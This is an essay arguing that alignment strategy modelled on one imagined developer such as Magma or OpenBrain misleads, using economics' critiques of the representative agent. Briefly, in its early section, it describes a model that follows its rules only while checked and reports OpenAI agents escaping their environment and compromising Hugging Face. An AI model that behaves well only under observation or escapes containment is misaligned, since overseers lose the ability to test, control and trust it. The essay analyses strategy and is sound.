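# What alignment strategy misses by modeling a single representative frontier developer

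## Alignment strategy written for one developer

Alignment strategy is reasoning about who should do what, and in what order, to make advanced AI do what people intend and to avoid catastrophe. Strategists often address their advice to one imagined company that stands for every company building the most capable AI systems. Economists use a similar device, the representative agent, an imagined consumer or firm whose choices stand for those of a whole group. They have argued for decades about when it misleads. The same argument applies to AI developers, who differ in how careful and how far along they are, where they operate and what they stand to gain.

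In *How might we align transformative AI if it's developed very soon?* (2022), Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, considered how a company could align AI that changes the world about as much as the industrial revolution did. Karnofsky's imagined company, Magma, expects to be able to build such a system within a year. It has six months to two years before there is much chance that anyone else deploys one. Across the series of essays, Karnofsky advises Magma to use that time above all to align its own systems. It should also tighten security against thieves and the AI itself, look for deals with rivals (including mergers) that would ease the pressure to race, and publish evidence that helps other developers judge the danger.

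Karnofsky's advice to Magma, his hypothetical AI company, is reasonable but quite hard to apply to a real one. Suppose a real company's nearest rival would need six months to reach its present capability. If the rival is about as careful as the leader, losing that lead does little harm to safety, so the leader can take its time. But if the rival would deploy a dangerous system as soon as it had one, the lead is very valuable and using it up is risky. The companies' countries matter too, because two American companies that want to merge must satisfy competition law, while a deal between an American company and a Chinese one quickly involves both governments. Nobody can work through these questions for Magma, because Karnofsky didn't specify its country or name its rivals.

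### Frontier developers and misalignment

A frontier developer is a company or state project that trains AI models at or near the highest current level of capability. OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic are the usual examples. Lawmakers need a more precise definition, and *Catastrophic Liability* (2025) notes that the EU's AI Act imposes duties on providers of frontier models according to thresholds of computing power and assessments of what the models can do. A threshold like this determines which developers belong to the group, but not how similar they are.

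A misaligned AI system pursues something other than what its developers or users intended. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah et al., 2025) lists misalignment as one of four areas of risk from advanced AI, along with misuse, mistakes and structural risks, which come from how many people and organisations interact. Misalignment is hard to rule out partly because of how developers make these systems. *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo et al., 2025), a month-by-month scenario of how superhuman AI might arrive, explains that a developer trains a huge neural network to predict text, then trains it further to follow instructions and comply with a written document of goals and rules. No programmer writes the model's behaviour line by line. The developer can test what the model does, but cannot inspect it to confirm that training instilled the rules. A model that follows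 them only while someone is checking would pass many of the same tests.

People inside the companies say openly that alignment remains unsolved. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) quotes Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, as writing that "no lab has solved alignment and monitoring to a sufficient degree" to keep scaling responsibly at maximum speed for much longer. The month before, OpenAI's AI agents had escaped their intended environment and compromised Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and OpenAI paused parts of its frontier development. That pause applied only to OpenAI, although Pachocki's statement was about every lab.

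Strategists try to decide whether anyone should slow down, when, and how to use the extra time. In *Early US policy priorities for AGI*, Marsh sorts the possibilities into four plans for reaching artificial general intelligence (AGI), which OpenAI defines as AI that outperforms humans at most economically valuable work.

- Plan A is an international agreement, chiefly between the United States and China, to slow down, with verification on both sides.
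- Plan B does without a strong agreement. The US government helps build a lead of at least a year and then "burns" it, using the time to have AI systems do alignment research.
- Plan C leaves the race to one or more companies that worry somewhat about alignment and gather as much computing power as they can, so as to buy time for safety later.
- In Plan D private labs race, the leading company does not worry about alignment, and a handful of its employees work on the risk anyway.

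Marsh thinks Plan A is by far the best and Plans C and D are the most likely. C and D differ mainly in the attitude of the leading developer. The classification doesn't consider the runner-up's attitude, although that largely determines what a worried leader risks by slowing down.

### OpenBrain, Magma and the identical firms

*AI 2027* uses a fictional leading company, OpenBrain, "to avoid singling out any one existing company", and places its competitors three to nine months behind. It counts DeepSeek, Tencent and Alibaba among China's strong projects, but a footnote introduces a fictional Chinese company, DeepCent, for the same reason.

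OpenBrain has rivals with interests of their own, but they play a very small part in the story. In July 2027, the trailing American companies see that they can no longer compete and lobby for immediate rules to slow OpenBrain down, too late to have any effect. By August, American companies together hold 70% of the world's computing power for AI, and China holds 10%. OpenBrain's share is 20%, so its unnamed American rivals hold 50%, two and a half times as much. The authors do keep the companies separate in the wargames they run, and one author has since come to think that the real race is closer than the one in the scenario.

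*AI 2027* is a forecast and explicitly does not recommend anything in it, whereas Karnofsky's Magma essays give advice. The name Magma comes from the researcher Ajeya Cotra, whose account of how training could go wrong was Karnofsky's starting point. He used a single company to keep the discussion concrete and simple. A later essay adds a hypothetical monitoring agency. Karnofsky did not expect these to be the only two actors that matter, but he claimed that readers could mostly infer from them what everyone else should be doing.

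That inference makes Magma a representative developer, an imagined company whose choices stand for those of all frontier developers. This is a substantial assumption. Karnofsky also made Magma and the agency good actors who trust each other, though he acknowledged that this was a rosy setup. A company that doubts the agency's motives, or that doesn't worry about misalignment at all, can't infer its own best course from Magma's.

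Even adding more companies as careful as Magma changes the plan, because it gives Magma options it wouldn't have if it were the only careful one. *Discussing how to align transformative AI if it's developed very soon*, a response to the first Magma essay, starts from Karnofsky's view that people worry too much about who builds the technology first and too little about the pressure to race. On that view, Magma might help other trusted developers align their systems, or sign agreements to deploy whichever AI is most aligned, no matter who built it. It might even hold back a fairly well-aligned system of its own because another developer's is better.

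Joshua Clymer's *Planning for extreme AI risks* (2025) builds a full plan around the same company. Magma's only aim here is to minimise risks on the scale of a takeover by AI systems or by the people who control them, and it is within a few months of the frontier. Until AI speeds up research on AI software about threefold, Clymer would have Magma scale up nearly as fast as it can, avoiding safety work that would slow it by more than roughly 5%. Part of the argument is that slowing down at that stage probably wouldn't make anyone else slow down. It is reasonable for one company to consider this. But if five companies each see themselves as Magma, all five will scale at close to full speed, and each can use the other four to justify doing so.

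Some alignment strategies are written for a real company instead of an invented one. In *The Checklist* (2024), Sam Bowman, who leads a safety research group at Anthropic, describes what Anthropic "or another similarly positioned AI developer" would need to accomplish. He is open about this narrower audience, but a reader at a different company still has to judge whether its position is similar enough.

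Other strategy writing describes a type of developer rather than a named company. Redwood Research studies how to use AI systems safely even when they may be misaligned. Its *Efficient tradeoffs and the safety-usefulness tradeoff model* describes a "rushed reasonable developer", which shares the strategist's values and beliefs but works under constraints that force it to keep building. For instance, it might have a competitor a year behind and think it would be disastrous for that competitor to catch up. It will therefore give up only a limited amount of usefulness for safety, and strategists call that amount its safety budget.

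Mathematical models of AI races instead include more than one company. In the simplest models, N firms have the same costs, prospects and fear of disaster, so the modeller only has to work out what one firm would do.

### The average developer, the leader and the identical copy

A "representative" developer can be the average of the group, its leader, or one of N identical copies. Each needs different advice, but they are easy to confuse because a single name like Magma can refer to any of them.

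In an appendix, Clymer gives rules for what Magma should do once AI has greatly accelerated AI research. If a coordinated pause is plausible, Magma should always choose it. Otherwise, the decision depends on Magma's position in the race. If it is unlikely to be decisively overtaken, it should stay in the race and aim to hand its research over to AI systems that are at least as trustworthy as its human staff. If it is likely to be overtaken, Clymer says it should "self-destruct", meaning give up its place near the front and spend far more on safety. It might stop all capabilities work, move its chips and staff to alignment, and press governments to intervene. Clymer's reason is that a company six months behind may have only a few months left to influence anyone at the front. Clymer holds these last two rules weakly.

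In a hypothetical industry of five developers, one leads, and the other four would need six, seven, eight and nine months to reach its present capability. No joint pause is in sight.

The leading developer is six months ahead. Under Clymer's rules, it stays in the race and has some time to make its systems safe before anyone catches up.

The average developer is (0 + 6 + 7 + 8 + 9) / 5 = 6 months behind. If that is far enough behind to be decisively overtaken, it should self-destruct under Clymer's rules. A strategist who had this average developer in mind and published the advice for "the lab" would be telling the leader to give up its six-month lead, and a worse company might take first place.

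If the strategist instead models five identical developers, none is ahead or behind, so every company counts as "in the pack" and stays there. If one slows down alone, the other four overtake it. Unilateral restraint therefore looks almost pointless, and the strategist focuses on a single limit that binds every developer. But in the actual industry of five, the leader could have slowed down for months without losing first place.

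A reader commenting on Clymer's plan ran into this problem when substituting real companies for Magma. The reader had believed both that Magma should self-destruct immediately and that other labs would look on with pity and keep going if it did. The reader then imagined OpenAI, which seemed to be in the lead at the time, announcing that its AI had done something extremely dangerous and that it was shutting down. The reader guessed there was perhaps a 15% chance that the important actors would listen. If Anthropic, xAI or DeepSeek shut down instead, the reader expected the others to ignore it. The reader had plainly been picturing more than one company as Magma, though these estimates are guesses in a comment thread, and only the OpenAI case includes a frightening incident.

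### Why authors simplify

Authors have decent reasons for writing this way. A plan involves hard questions about timing, such as when to stop preparing for future dangers and start dealing with present ones, and readers can follow the argument more easily if the company's aims and position stay fixed. Writing for one developer also keeps advice practical. Redwood Research notes in an essay that staff at AI companies often complain about impractical suggestions from safety researchers, and it credits the habit of thinking as one hard-pressed developer with producing better ones. It also worries that the habit may have drawn too much thought towards how best to use weak influence, and too little towards how to cause major changes in what developers do.

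Secrecy is probably another reason. Marsh observes that a significant proportion of AGI development already happens in secret. An outsider writing a plan for a particular company would need to know how good its unreleased models are, how far behind its rivals are, and how much its leadership would slow down for safety. Employees who know these things may not be free to publish them. An author who invents a company can stipulate them instead.

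Naming real companies is also awkward. A scenario in which a real company loses control of its AI reads like an accusation, and a plan built around a real "responsible developer" reads like an endorsement. Names date quickly too. Karnofsky remarked in the Magma essays that the companies disagreed radically about which of them would matter most. Readers still try to guess which company a fictional name stands for. Another commenter told Clymer that Magma "sounds most like Anthropic".

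Scenario writers can do without a central company when their question requires it. The AI Futures Project, the group behind OpenBrain, published *AI 2040* in July 2026 as a recommendation, not a prediction. In this scenario, decisive action by the American and Chinese governments delays superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. According to a summary in 80,000 Hours' *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, one of the plan's four principles is to let multiple companies in multiple countries reach comparable capability, so that no single project builds an overwhelming lead. The plan thus tries to change the gap between developers, whose size Karnofsky and Clymer had to assume before they could begin.

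## The representative agent in economics and the case against it

Karnofsky expected readers to infer from Magma what other companies should do. Economists have made similar inferences since at least 1881, when Francis Edgeworth discussed an account of trade between two dealers. He called each dealer a "representative particular" and assumed a class of competitors behind each one. Alan Kirman, in *Whom or What Does the Representative Individual Represent?* (1992), notes that Edgeworth at least had two dealers, who could trade with each other. The macroeconomists Kirman was criticising usually modelled only one agent.

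Alfred Marshall's representative firm came soon after Edgeworth's dealers. According to James Hartley's *Retrospectives* (1996), Marshall invented it to draw a supply curve for an industry whose firms differed. It was a typical firm rather than an average one. Kevin Hoover, in *Does Macroeconomics Need Microfoundations?* (2001), describes it as a firm at a stage of life without the peculiarities of very young, small firms or very old, large ones. Hoover compares it to a typical molecule, which helps a physicist explain how a gas behaves. On this comparison, the modern representative agent treats the whole gas as one giant molecule, even though a single molecule of any size has no pressure.

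Lionel Robbins attacked Marshall's idea in a 1928 essay, *The Representative Firm* (reprinted 1997), calling it "some pale visitant from the world of the unborn". He couldn't find the idea in the first edition of Marshall's *Principles of Economics* (1890), although other economists date it to that edition. Critics also objected that the representative firm couldn't account for growth and that it hid important differences. According to Hartley, the critics won and the idea disappeared from economics.

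The representative agent came back in the 1970s as a model of whole economies. Hoover's *Microfoundational Programs* (2010) traces this version to Robert Lucas and the "new classical" economists. The modeller works out how one person would choose between work and leisure, for instance, and uses the answer to describe a country. If that person would consume 10% more when technology improves by 5%, the modeller assumes that national consumption also rises by 10%. Hartley's encyclopedia entry *Representative Agent* gives this example and remarks that nobody has ever written an explicit defence of the technique, even though it became the main way of studying the macroeconomy in the 1980s.

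### The Lucas critique

The revival owed much to Lucas's *Econometric Policy Evaluation* (1976). Economists at the time advised governments with large statistical models, whose equations described how consumption, investment and wages had moved in the past. They judged a new policy by putting it into the equations and calculating the result. Lucas accepted that these models forecast well over short periods, but argued that they were no guide to the effects of a policy change. Each equation summarises decisions that people made while expecting the government to behave in a certain way. When that behaviour changes, people revise their expectations and decide differently, so the old equation no longer holds.

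One of Lucas's examples is a tax credit for companies that buy equipment. Companies that expect the credit to end next year will buy sooner, which is the point of using one against a recession, while companies that think it is permanent have no reason to hurry. The leading estimates of the day treated every credit as permanent. Assuming a 14% cost of capital and 15% annual depreciation, Lucas calculated that switching on a frequent but always short-lived credit would stimulate about seven times as much investment as those estimates implied. For a credit that is typically off for five years and on for one, it would stimulate about 4.5 times as much. Lucas presented these figures as rough and expected a more realistic treatment of delays to reduce them somewhat.

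Another example is the Phillips curve, the historical tendency for unemployment to be low when inflation is high. Many models implied that a government could buy permanently lower unemployment by accepting more inflation. In Lucas's alternative, suppliers are spread over many markets, and each sees the price of its own good before it learns what is happening to prices elsewhere. When that price goes up, the supplier can't tell whether customers want more of this particular good or whether all prices are rising, so it produces a little more. In simplified form:

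output − normal output = θβ × (inflation − expected inflation)

Here β measures how readily suppliers shift production from one period to another, and θ is the share of unexpected price movement that is specific to one market. As long as policy stays the same, an economist will find a steady relationship in the data, with slope θβ. If the government tries to exploit it by raising average inflation from 2% to 6%, output returns to normal once suppliers expect 6%, because the bracket averages zero again. If the government also makes inflation more erratic, a given price rise is more likely to be general inflation, so θ falls and even surprises have less effect.

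Economists therefore wanted to build models from things that a change of policy would not alter, and they settled on people's tastes and the available technology, which they called "deep parameters". As Hoover describes the usual response, a prediction was safe from the critique only if the modeller derived it from a well-specified problem in which someone with fixed tastes does as well as possible under the policy in force. But nobody can write down and solve that problem for millions of different households, so economists solved it for one and applied the solution to everyone. *A Skeptical Note on the New Econometrics* (1983) describes researchers interpreting economy-wide data on prices and quantities as the choices of representative consumers and firms.

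Lucas's argument doesn't require this last step. Lucas argues that decisions depend on expected policy, which can be true of a million households that all decide differently. His Phillips curve example even requires more than one market. A single supplier who sold everything in the economy would know the general price level from its own prices, so it could never mistake inflation for a rise in the relative price of its goods. Hoover objects that representative-agent models look like studies of individual choice but are just as aggregate as the statistical models they replaced, because their "individual" has the whole national income to spend.

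The critique itself applies to AI developers. A company that was willing to delay a release in the past was responding to the rivals and rules it faced at the time, and it may behave quite differently when those change. A strategist can account for that without assuming that every company will change in the same way.

### Gorman's condition

In 1953 the economist W. M. Gorman worked out when a group's total demand depends only on its total income, regardless of who has the money. Matthew Jackson and Leeat Yariv, in *The Non-Existence of Representative Agents* (2018), state the requirement as follows. If D is the representative's demand, p the prices and yᵢ the income of member i, then

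D(p, y₁ + y₂ + … + yₙ) = D₁(p, y₁) + D₂(p, y₂) + … + Dₙ(p, yₙ)

for every possible division of the income. Suppose one member gives another a pound. Total income is the same, so the left side doesn't change. The right side must therefore stay the same too, which means that the receiver's purchases rise by exactly as much as the giver's fall. For this to hold between any two members at any level of income, everyone must respond to an extra pound in the same way:

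Dᵢ(p, yᵢ) = aᵢ(p) + b(p) × yᵢ

The members can differ in aᵢ, the part of their demand that doesn't depend on income, but they all have the same b, the response to an extra pound. Total demand is therefore the sum of the aᵢ plus b times total income, however that income is distributed.

Suppose two consumers, Ann and Ben, share an income of 200. In the first case, Ann spends 10 plus a fifth of her income on food, and Ben spends 30 plus a fifth of his. Ben likes food more, but both spend a fifth of any extra pound on it. In the second case, Ann spends half of her income on food and Ben spends a quarter of his. Hoover uses tastes of this second kind to show how aggregation fails.

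| Incomes (Ann, Ben) | Food spending, same response to an extra pound | Food spending, different responses |
|---|---|---|
| 100, 100 | 30 + 50 = 80 | 50 + 25 = 75 |
| 150, 50 | 40 + 40 = 80 | 75 + 12.5 = 87.5 |
| 50, 150 | 20 + 60 = 80 | 25 + 37.5 = 62.5 |

In the first case, a representative consumer who spends 40 plus a fifth of total income on food is right every time. In the second, a representative based on equal incomes would spend 75 and would be wrong as soon as money moved between Ann and Ben. Kirman mentions that a representative can work in cases like the second if we assume that each person's share of total income never changes, but then it works only for questions in which nobody gains income relative to anybody else.

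For AI developers, the corresponding condition would be that an extra month of lead produces the same amount of additional safety work whichever company has it. A strategist could then add up the months and ignore who was ahead. But if one company would use the month for testing and another would use it to train a larger model, the strategist could learn very little from the total about how much safety work to expect.

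Gorman's condition is about demand for goods, and Jackson and Yariv show that a similar difficulty arises with preferences more generally. One of their examples concerns attitudes to risk. Economists often assume that a person's relative risk aversion, meaning reluctance to gamble a given proportion of what they have, doesn't depend on how much they have. Suppose two people share a reward, and their risk aversions are 0.2 and 0.8. If a representative gives their preferences equal weight, its risk aversion under Jackson and Yariv's formula is 0.5 when the reward is 1 and about 0.24 when the reward is 100. The representative becomes less risk-averse as the reward grows, although neither person does. When each person has a separate reward, Jackson and Yariv prove that a representative of the same type as its members exists only if their preferences are linear in what they receive, which rules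 out any aversion to risk.

### The Sonnenschein-Mantel-Debreu result

Ordinary assumptions about a group's members, which are weaker than Gorman's condition, don't guarantee that the group's total demand will be reasonably well behaved, let alone that the group will behave exactly like one person. Hugo Sonnenschein, Rolf Mantel and Gérard Debreu showed this in the early 1970s.

Kirman explains the result for the simplest kind of economy, in which people bring goods to a market and trade them. A person's excess demand at prices p is what they want at those prices minus what they brought. The sum over everyone is the total excess demand Z(p), and the economy is in equilibrium when prices make Z(p) zero for every good. Three properties carry over from individuals to the total.

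- It is continuous, so it doesn't jump when prices change very slightly.
- It satisfies Walras' law, p·Z(p) = 0. Everyone spends exactly what their own goods are worth, so the total value of excess demand is always zero.
- Only relative prices count. Doubling every price changes nothing, or in symbols Z(λp) = Z(p) for any positive λ.

Debreu proved that no other property has to carry over. For any function with these three properties, there is a group of ordinary consumers whose total excess demand equals that function, as long as no price gets too close to zero.

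Consistency is one property that can be lost when consumers are grouped together. A textbook consumer who chooses x when y is affordable won't later choose y when x is affordable, but a group of such consumers may, because price changes also redistribute income. When the price of bread rises, people who brought bread to the market get richer relative to everyone else, and Ann and Ben's food spending shows how much such a shift can matter.

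Without that consistency, the equilibrium may be neither unique nor stable. In the usual picture, excess demand for a good falls as its price rises and crosses zero once. If the curve can have any continuous shape, it might cross zero three times, falling through it at a price of 1, rising through it at 2 and falling through it again at 3. Suppose the price rises when people want more than there is and falls when they want less. A price slightly above 2 then rises to 3, and a price slightly below 2 falls to 1, so the equilibrium at 2 is unstable. The other two are stable, but which one the economy reaches depends on where it started.

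This complicates policy advice, because the standard way to estimate a policy's effect is to compare the equilibrium before it with the equilibrium after it. If there are several of each, it is unclear which ones to compare. A single textbook consumer always produces one stable equilibrium. Kirman thinks this is much of the representative agent's appeal, and objects that economists are assuming the stability they ought to explain.

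Making the members more alike doesn't solve the problem. Kirman and K. Koch showed in 1986 that total demand can still take almost any shape when everyone has identical preferences and nearly identical incomes. Making people more different sometimes helps. Suppose each consumer buys nothing until the price falls to some threshold, then buys a lot. If they all have the same threshold, total demand jumps there. If their thresholds are spread out, the jumps happen at different prices and total demand is fairly smooth. This smoothing needs many consumers, but there are only a handful of frontier AI developers, and a sudden decision by one of them can be a large part of what the whole industry does.

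### Kirman's four objections

Kirman concluded that the representative agent "deserves a decent burial", partly because a one-person economy has nobody to trade with. Such an economy has no meaningful stock market, and it is a poor place to study unemployment, which Kirman regards as a failure of coordination. A model with one AI developer similarly has no race and nobody to make an agreement with. Defenders could reply that they use such models only for questions that don't involve coordination. Kirman makes four further objections to answer that reply.

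His first objection concerns prediction. The Sonnenschein-Mantel-Debreu result shows that even if every member of a group pursues its own goals consistently, the group need not act like one consistent individual. Orderly behaviour by the group also doesn't show that its members are rational. An AI industry might race steadily towards an outcome that every company in it would prefer to avoid, and an observer who treated the industry as one person would conclude that it wanted that outcome.

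The next objection concerns policy. Even if a representative agent matches the group's total behaviour today, it may not match after a policy change, because new policies often affect some members more than others, sometimes by design. Kirman takes two examples from economists who noticed this difficulty themselves. In one, constructed by John Geweke in 1985, an economist who relies on a representative agent miscalculates the effects of production subsidies.

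The other example is Kupiec and Sharpe's *Animal Spirits, Margin Requirements, and Stock Price Volatility* (1991). A margin requirement is the minimum share of a stock purchase that investors must pay for with their own money, and regulators hope that limiting borrowing in this way will make prices less volatile. As Guo (2009) explains, the paper's model has two types of investor with different tolerances for risk.

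A model with a single representative investor could mislead a regulator. Suppose a bold investor has 100, borrows 200 and buys 300 of stock, so her own money covers a third of it. A cautious investor has 100, buys 60 of stock and keeps the rest in cash. The average investor then has 100 and holds 180 of stock, with about 56% of it covered by her own money. Now the regulator requires investors to cover at least 50% of their stock with their own money. The average investor already complies, so the model predicts no effect. But at unchanged prices, the bold investor has to cut her holding from 300 to 200, which reduces total demand for stock from 360 to 260.

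Kupiec and Sharpe found that a requirement that binds can either raise or lower volatility. The effect depends on why investors' average willingness to bear risk changes, so knowing the average alone isn't enough to predict even the direction of the effect. As with the bold investor, a limit on AI training that the average developer already meets could still stop the most aggressive one.

Kirman's third objection, about welfare, applies even if the representative predicts total behaviour perfectly before and after a policy. Economists often recommend the outcome the representative prefers. But in a numerical example Michael Jerison produced in 1984, the representative prefers situation a to situation b, while both of the people it represents prefer b. This is possible because economists infer the representative's preferences from the group's total purchases, and the totals don't record how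 well off each person is.

A later example in Jerison's *Nonrepresentative Representative Consumers* (1997) shows how much a representative consumer's welfare can differ from that of the people it represents. When the price of one good doubles, each of two consumers would need 75% more income to be as well off as before, but their representative would need only about 12% more. If the government gave everyone 40% more, both consumers would be worse off than before the price rise, yet their representative would be better off. The result depends on the consumers having unusual tastes. Once their income falls short of full compensation, they sharply reduce their purchases of the good whose price rose. Because the representative's tastes match total purchases, it then appears not to mind further increases in that price.

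Jerison himself thinks banishing representative consumers on these grounds would go too far. In the 1984 example, a payment of less than 0.5% of total income would bring the representative into agreement with the people it stood for. In examples built on the preferences that macroeconomists usually assume, the discrepancy in required income stayed below 3.4%. A 2006 version of the paper shows that large conflicts require a Giffen good, one that people buy more of when its price rises, and these are rare. The welfare objection is therefore correct in principle but probably minor in most macroeconomics. It also matters less for alignment strategy, because most people who would suffer from a catastrophe don't work for an AI developer, and developers' preferences are a poor measure of what is good.

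The last objection is that when a representative-agent model makes a wrong prediction, economists can't tell from the failure alone whether to blame its assumption about how people behave or its assumption that the whole group behaves like a single person. Kirman's main example is the theory that people base their spending on the income they expect over the long run. In the United States, changes in labour income tend to last, so the theory implies that consumption should respond strongly to them. Actual consumption is much smoother. Many economists took this as evidence against the theory, or tried to save it by assuming that their single consumer had very elaborate foresight. Richard Clarida instead modelled people who all follow the theory and save for retirement, and who differ only in age. Their total consumption was about as smooth as actual consumption.

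The same confusion could easily arise with AI. If spending on more powerful models keeps rising after a serious accident, every developer may have ignored the accident, or the careful ones may have slowed down and investors moved their money to the others. Someone who models the industry as one developer will see only indifference, and may stop publishing warnings even if those warnings had persuaded several companies.

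Kirman shows that a representative agent can mislead, but apart from Jerison's calculations he gives little indication of how large the errors usually are. Hoover allows that the representative agent may be a reasonable idealisation where aggregation loses little, and says that only its record can settle whether it is. The macroeconomist John Cochrane (2023) thinks that record favours the simpler models, since heterogeneity "never has seemed to matter much in the end", though he adds that he would be happy to be proved wrong.

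## What economists found when they let agents differ

Serious evidence supports Cochrane's view that differences between people rarely matter much in the end. Economists who use a representative agent know that households differ, but they mostly want to predict totals, such as a country's consumption, in which individual differences may nearly cancel out. Kirman showed that a representative agent can give badly wrong results, and Gorman worked out when it is exactly right, but an economist can accept an error of a hundredth of a percent. The size of the error depends on how unequal people are and how differently they respond, and economists could calculate it only once they had learned to solve models with thousands of different households on a computer.

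### Krusell and Smith's forecast

The best-known calculation of this kind is Per Krusell and Anthony Smith's *Income and Wealth Heterogeneity in the Macroeconomy* (1998). Households in their model earn a wage when they have a job and nothing when they don't. Unemployment is 4% in good times and 10% in bad times. Households can't borrow or buy insurance against losing a job, so they protect themselves by saving, and firms use the savings as capital. All households have the same preferences, but luck makes some richer than others.

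To decide how much to save, a household has to predict future wages and interest rates. These depend on total capital, which depends on how much everyone else saves. If rich and poor households save differently, each household would need to track everyone else's wealth. Households couldn't do this, and no computer could solve the model exactly.

Krusell and Smith instead gave their households a very crude forecast that uses only average wealth:

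log(average wealth next quarter) = a + b × log(average wealth this quarter)

Good times have one pair of values for a and b, and bad times have another. Krusell and Smith found them as follows.

1. Guess a and b.
2. Work out how much a household that believes the forecast would save at each level of wealth, with and without a job.
3. Simulate 5,000 such households for 11,000 quarters and discard the first 1,000.
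4. Fit the same equation to average wealth in the simulation, and use the new a and b as the next guess.
5. Stop when a and b no longer change.

Although the resulting forecast ignores how wealth is distributed, it explained 99.9998% of the variation in average wealth, with a typical error of about 0.003%. Some of this accuracy is due to wealth changing slowly, since even a forecast of no change would do fairly well. But the errors are so small that knowing the distribution of wealth could barely improve the forecast.

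The forecast works because most wealth belongs to people who save nearly the same proportion of an extra pound. A household with moderate savings can get through a spell of unemployment, so it behaves much like a very rich one. Only households with almost no savings behave differently, and they have little effect on total saving.

For example, suppose most households would still have 99p of an extra pound next quarter, while the poorest tenth would have only 80p. The poorest tenth own 1% of all wealth. If they lost a tenth of their wealth to the others, 0.1% of total wealth would change hands. Total saving would rise by 0.1% × (0.99 − 0.80), or about 0.02% of total wealth.

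Krusell and Smith's households come close to meeting Gorman's condition because their saving is nearly linear in wealth, except among the very poor. This holds even though they don't have the linear preferences that Jackson and Yariv's result requires.

In Krusell and Smith's first economy, the richest 1% of households held only about 3% of all wealth, compared with about 30% in the United States. They built a second version with much more realistic inequality by making some households more patient than others. Average wealth still gave an almost perfect forecast. But total consumption no longer moved like that of one household planning for the long run, because many households had little wealth and their spending followed their current income. So an average can predict a group very well even when the group doesn't behave like a single person.

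More recent work on interest rates also supports the one-household model in some circumstances. In *Heterogeneity and Aggregate Fluctuations*, Debortoli and Galí (2025) simulated households whose incomes fluctuate but who can borrow as much as they could ever repay. When the central bank changed interest rates unexpectedly, output in this economy had a correlation of 0.97 with output in a one-household model and was 1.22 times as volatile. A rate cut changes how cautiously poor households save, but those households account for only a small share of total consumption.

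### Households with little cash

Between a quarter and a third of American households have almost no cash or other money they can get at quickly, though many of them own something valuable that is costly to sell, such as a house. Economists call these households "hand-to-mouth" because they spend their income as it arrives. *Monetary Policy According to HANK* (Kaplan, Moll and Violante, 2018) reports estimates that they hold about 4% of wealth but do about 25% of the spending. Economists therefore need to account for these households when predicting total spending, even though they can nearly ignore them when predicting total saving.

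Kaplan and colleagues studied how an interest rate cut raises consumption. Its direct effect is to give people a reason to save less and spend more now. Its indirect effects come through income, as extra spending leads firms to hire more workers and pay them more, and the government can return some of its interest savings to the public.

In a model with one household, the direct effect does nearly all the work. The household plans over its whole life, so a temporary rise in income hardly changes its spending. In the simplest version,

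direct share = η / (ρ + η)

where ρ is the rate at which the household discounts the future and η measures how quickly interest rates return to normal. With ρ = 0.005 and η = 0.5 per quarter, the direct share is 0.5 / 0.505, or 99%.

Kaplan and colleagues then built a model with many households, whose wealth and spending habits resemble those in American data. On average, these households spend 16% of an unexpected $500 within three months. Studies of actual tax rebates put the figure at roughly 15% to 25%. In this model, only 19% of the effect of a rate cut is direct. Higher pay accounts for 51% and government transfers for 32%, while changes in the prices and returns of other assets slightly reduce the total.

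Hand-to-mouth households barely respond to the interest rate, but they spend most of any extra pay. Even households with savings respond less than the representative household does, because they earn less interest after a cut, worry about running short of cash later, and may move their savings into assets that pay more instead of spending them.

| Model | Rise in consumption per percentage-point cut | Direct share |
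|---|---|---|
| One household, simplest version | 2.00% | 99% |
| One household, with government debt and capital | 2.07% | 94% |
| Two types of household, simplest version | 2.00% | 69% |
| Two types, with government debt and capital | 2.77% | 50% |
| Many households, main version | 2.93% | 19% |
| Many households, all profits reinvested | 2.06% | 22% |

In the main version, the total response is almost 50% larger than in the one-household models. The indirect share stayed around 80% when Kaplan and colleagues varied many of their assumptions, but the total is much less certain. If firms reinvest all their profits, it falls to 2.06%, almost the same as in the one-household model with debt and capital. An economist who compared only these totals would see no problem with the one-household model.

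That economist could still give a central bank bad advice. In a model with one household, a large, brief rate cut has the same effect as a small, long one if the cumulative change in rates is the same. The large, brief cut can do more in a model with many households, because the government's interest bill falls sooner and it can hand out the money it saves sooner. The effect also depends much more on what the government does with that money. A model with one AI developer might similarly predict the industry's total spending on safety correctly but give a regulator the wrong idea of how to increase it.

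### Why the total can come out right anyway

In *Incomplete Markets and Aggregate Demand* (2016), Iván Werning studied economies in which households can't insure themselves against losing income. He found that interest rates and total consumption can be related just as they would be if there were only one household, when the risk to a household's income is acyclical, meaning no worse in recessions than in booms.

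Kaplan and colleagues explain how such a result can arise, using a simple economy with two types of household. Suppose that 70% of households are savers, who plan ahead, and 30% are spenders, who spend whatever they earn. A rate cut leads savers to consume 2% more. Savers are 70% of the economy, so total spending at first rises by 1.4%. Everyone's income rises with it, and the spenders' additional spending adds 0.3 × 1.4% = 0.42%. This raises incomes again and adds another 0.126%, and so on:

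1.4% + 0.42% + 0.126% + … = 1.4% / (1 − 0.3) = 2%

Total consumption therefore rises by exactly as much as if everyone were a saver. The spenders make the direct effect smaller, but their response to higher incomes fully offsets this.

This cancellation fails easily. If the government has debt equal to one quarter's output and gives spenders 30% of what it saves on interest, the response rises from 2% to 2 + 0.3/0.7 = 2.43%. Kaplan and colleagues note that if people can choose how much to work, the cancellation is exact only when a tiny rise in wages would make them willing to work any number of extra hours. Werning's condition is doubtful in practice, since Debortoli and Galí cite evidence that income risk rises in recessions.

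### Two types of household

A model with two types of household may be enough, but the usual version can be a poor substitute for a more detailed model. Debortoli and Galí compared several two-type models with more detailed ones. In the first detailed model, 30% of households are at their borrowing limit at any time. In the usual two-type model, 30% of households have no debts or assets and spend their wages. For the immediate effect of a rate cut on output, it gave a figure nearly three times the detailed model's, a worse match than a model with only one household gave. It also predicted that output would fall after an improvement in technology, while the detailed model predicted a small rise.

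Debortoli and Galí then made the hand-to-mouth households more realistic by giving them debts, lower productivity and a share of company profits. When interest rates fall, these households pay less on their debts and can spend more. But firms in the model make lower profits in a boom, which partly offsets the gain. How the two types differed mattered more than having a second type. With the added debts, lower productivity and profit share, the two-type model closely followed the detailed one after interest rates moved, with a correlation close to 1 and volatilities that differed by about 10%.

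The economist Johannes Wieland objected that a simple model has little point if you must first solve the complicated one to set its parameters. Debortoli and Galí did set their model's parameters that way, but they reply that economists could estimate the debts and incomes of hand-to-mouth households directly. Two-type models also don't match evidence from Norway, where lottery winners spend about half their winnings at first and keep spending them for several years. In a two-type model, the extra spending drops abruptly after one period.

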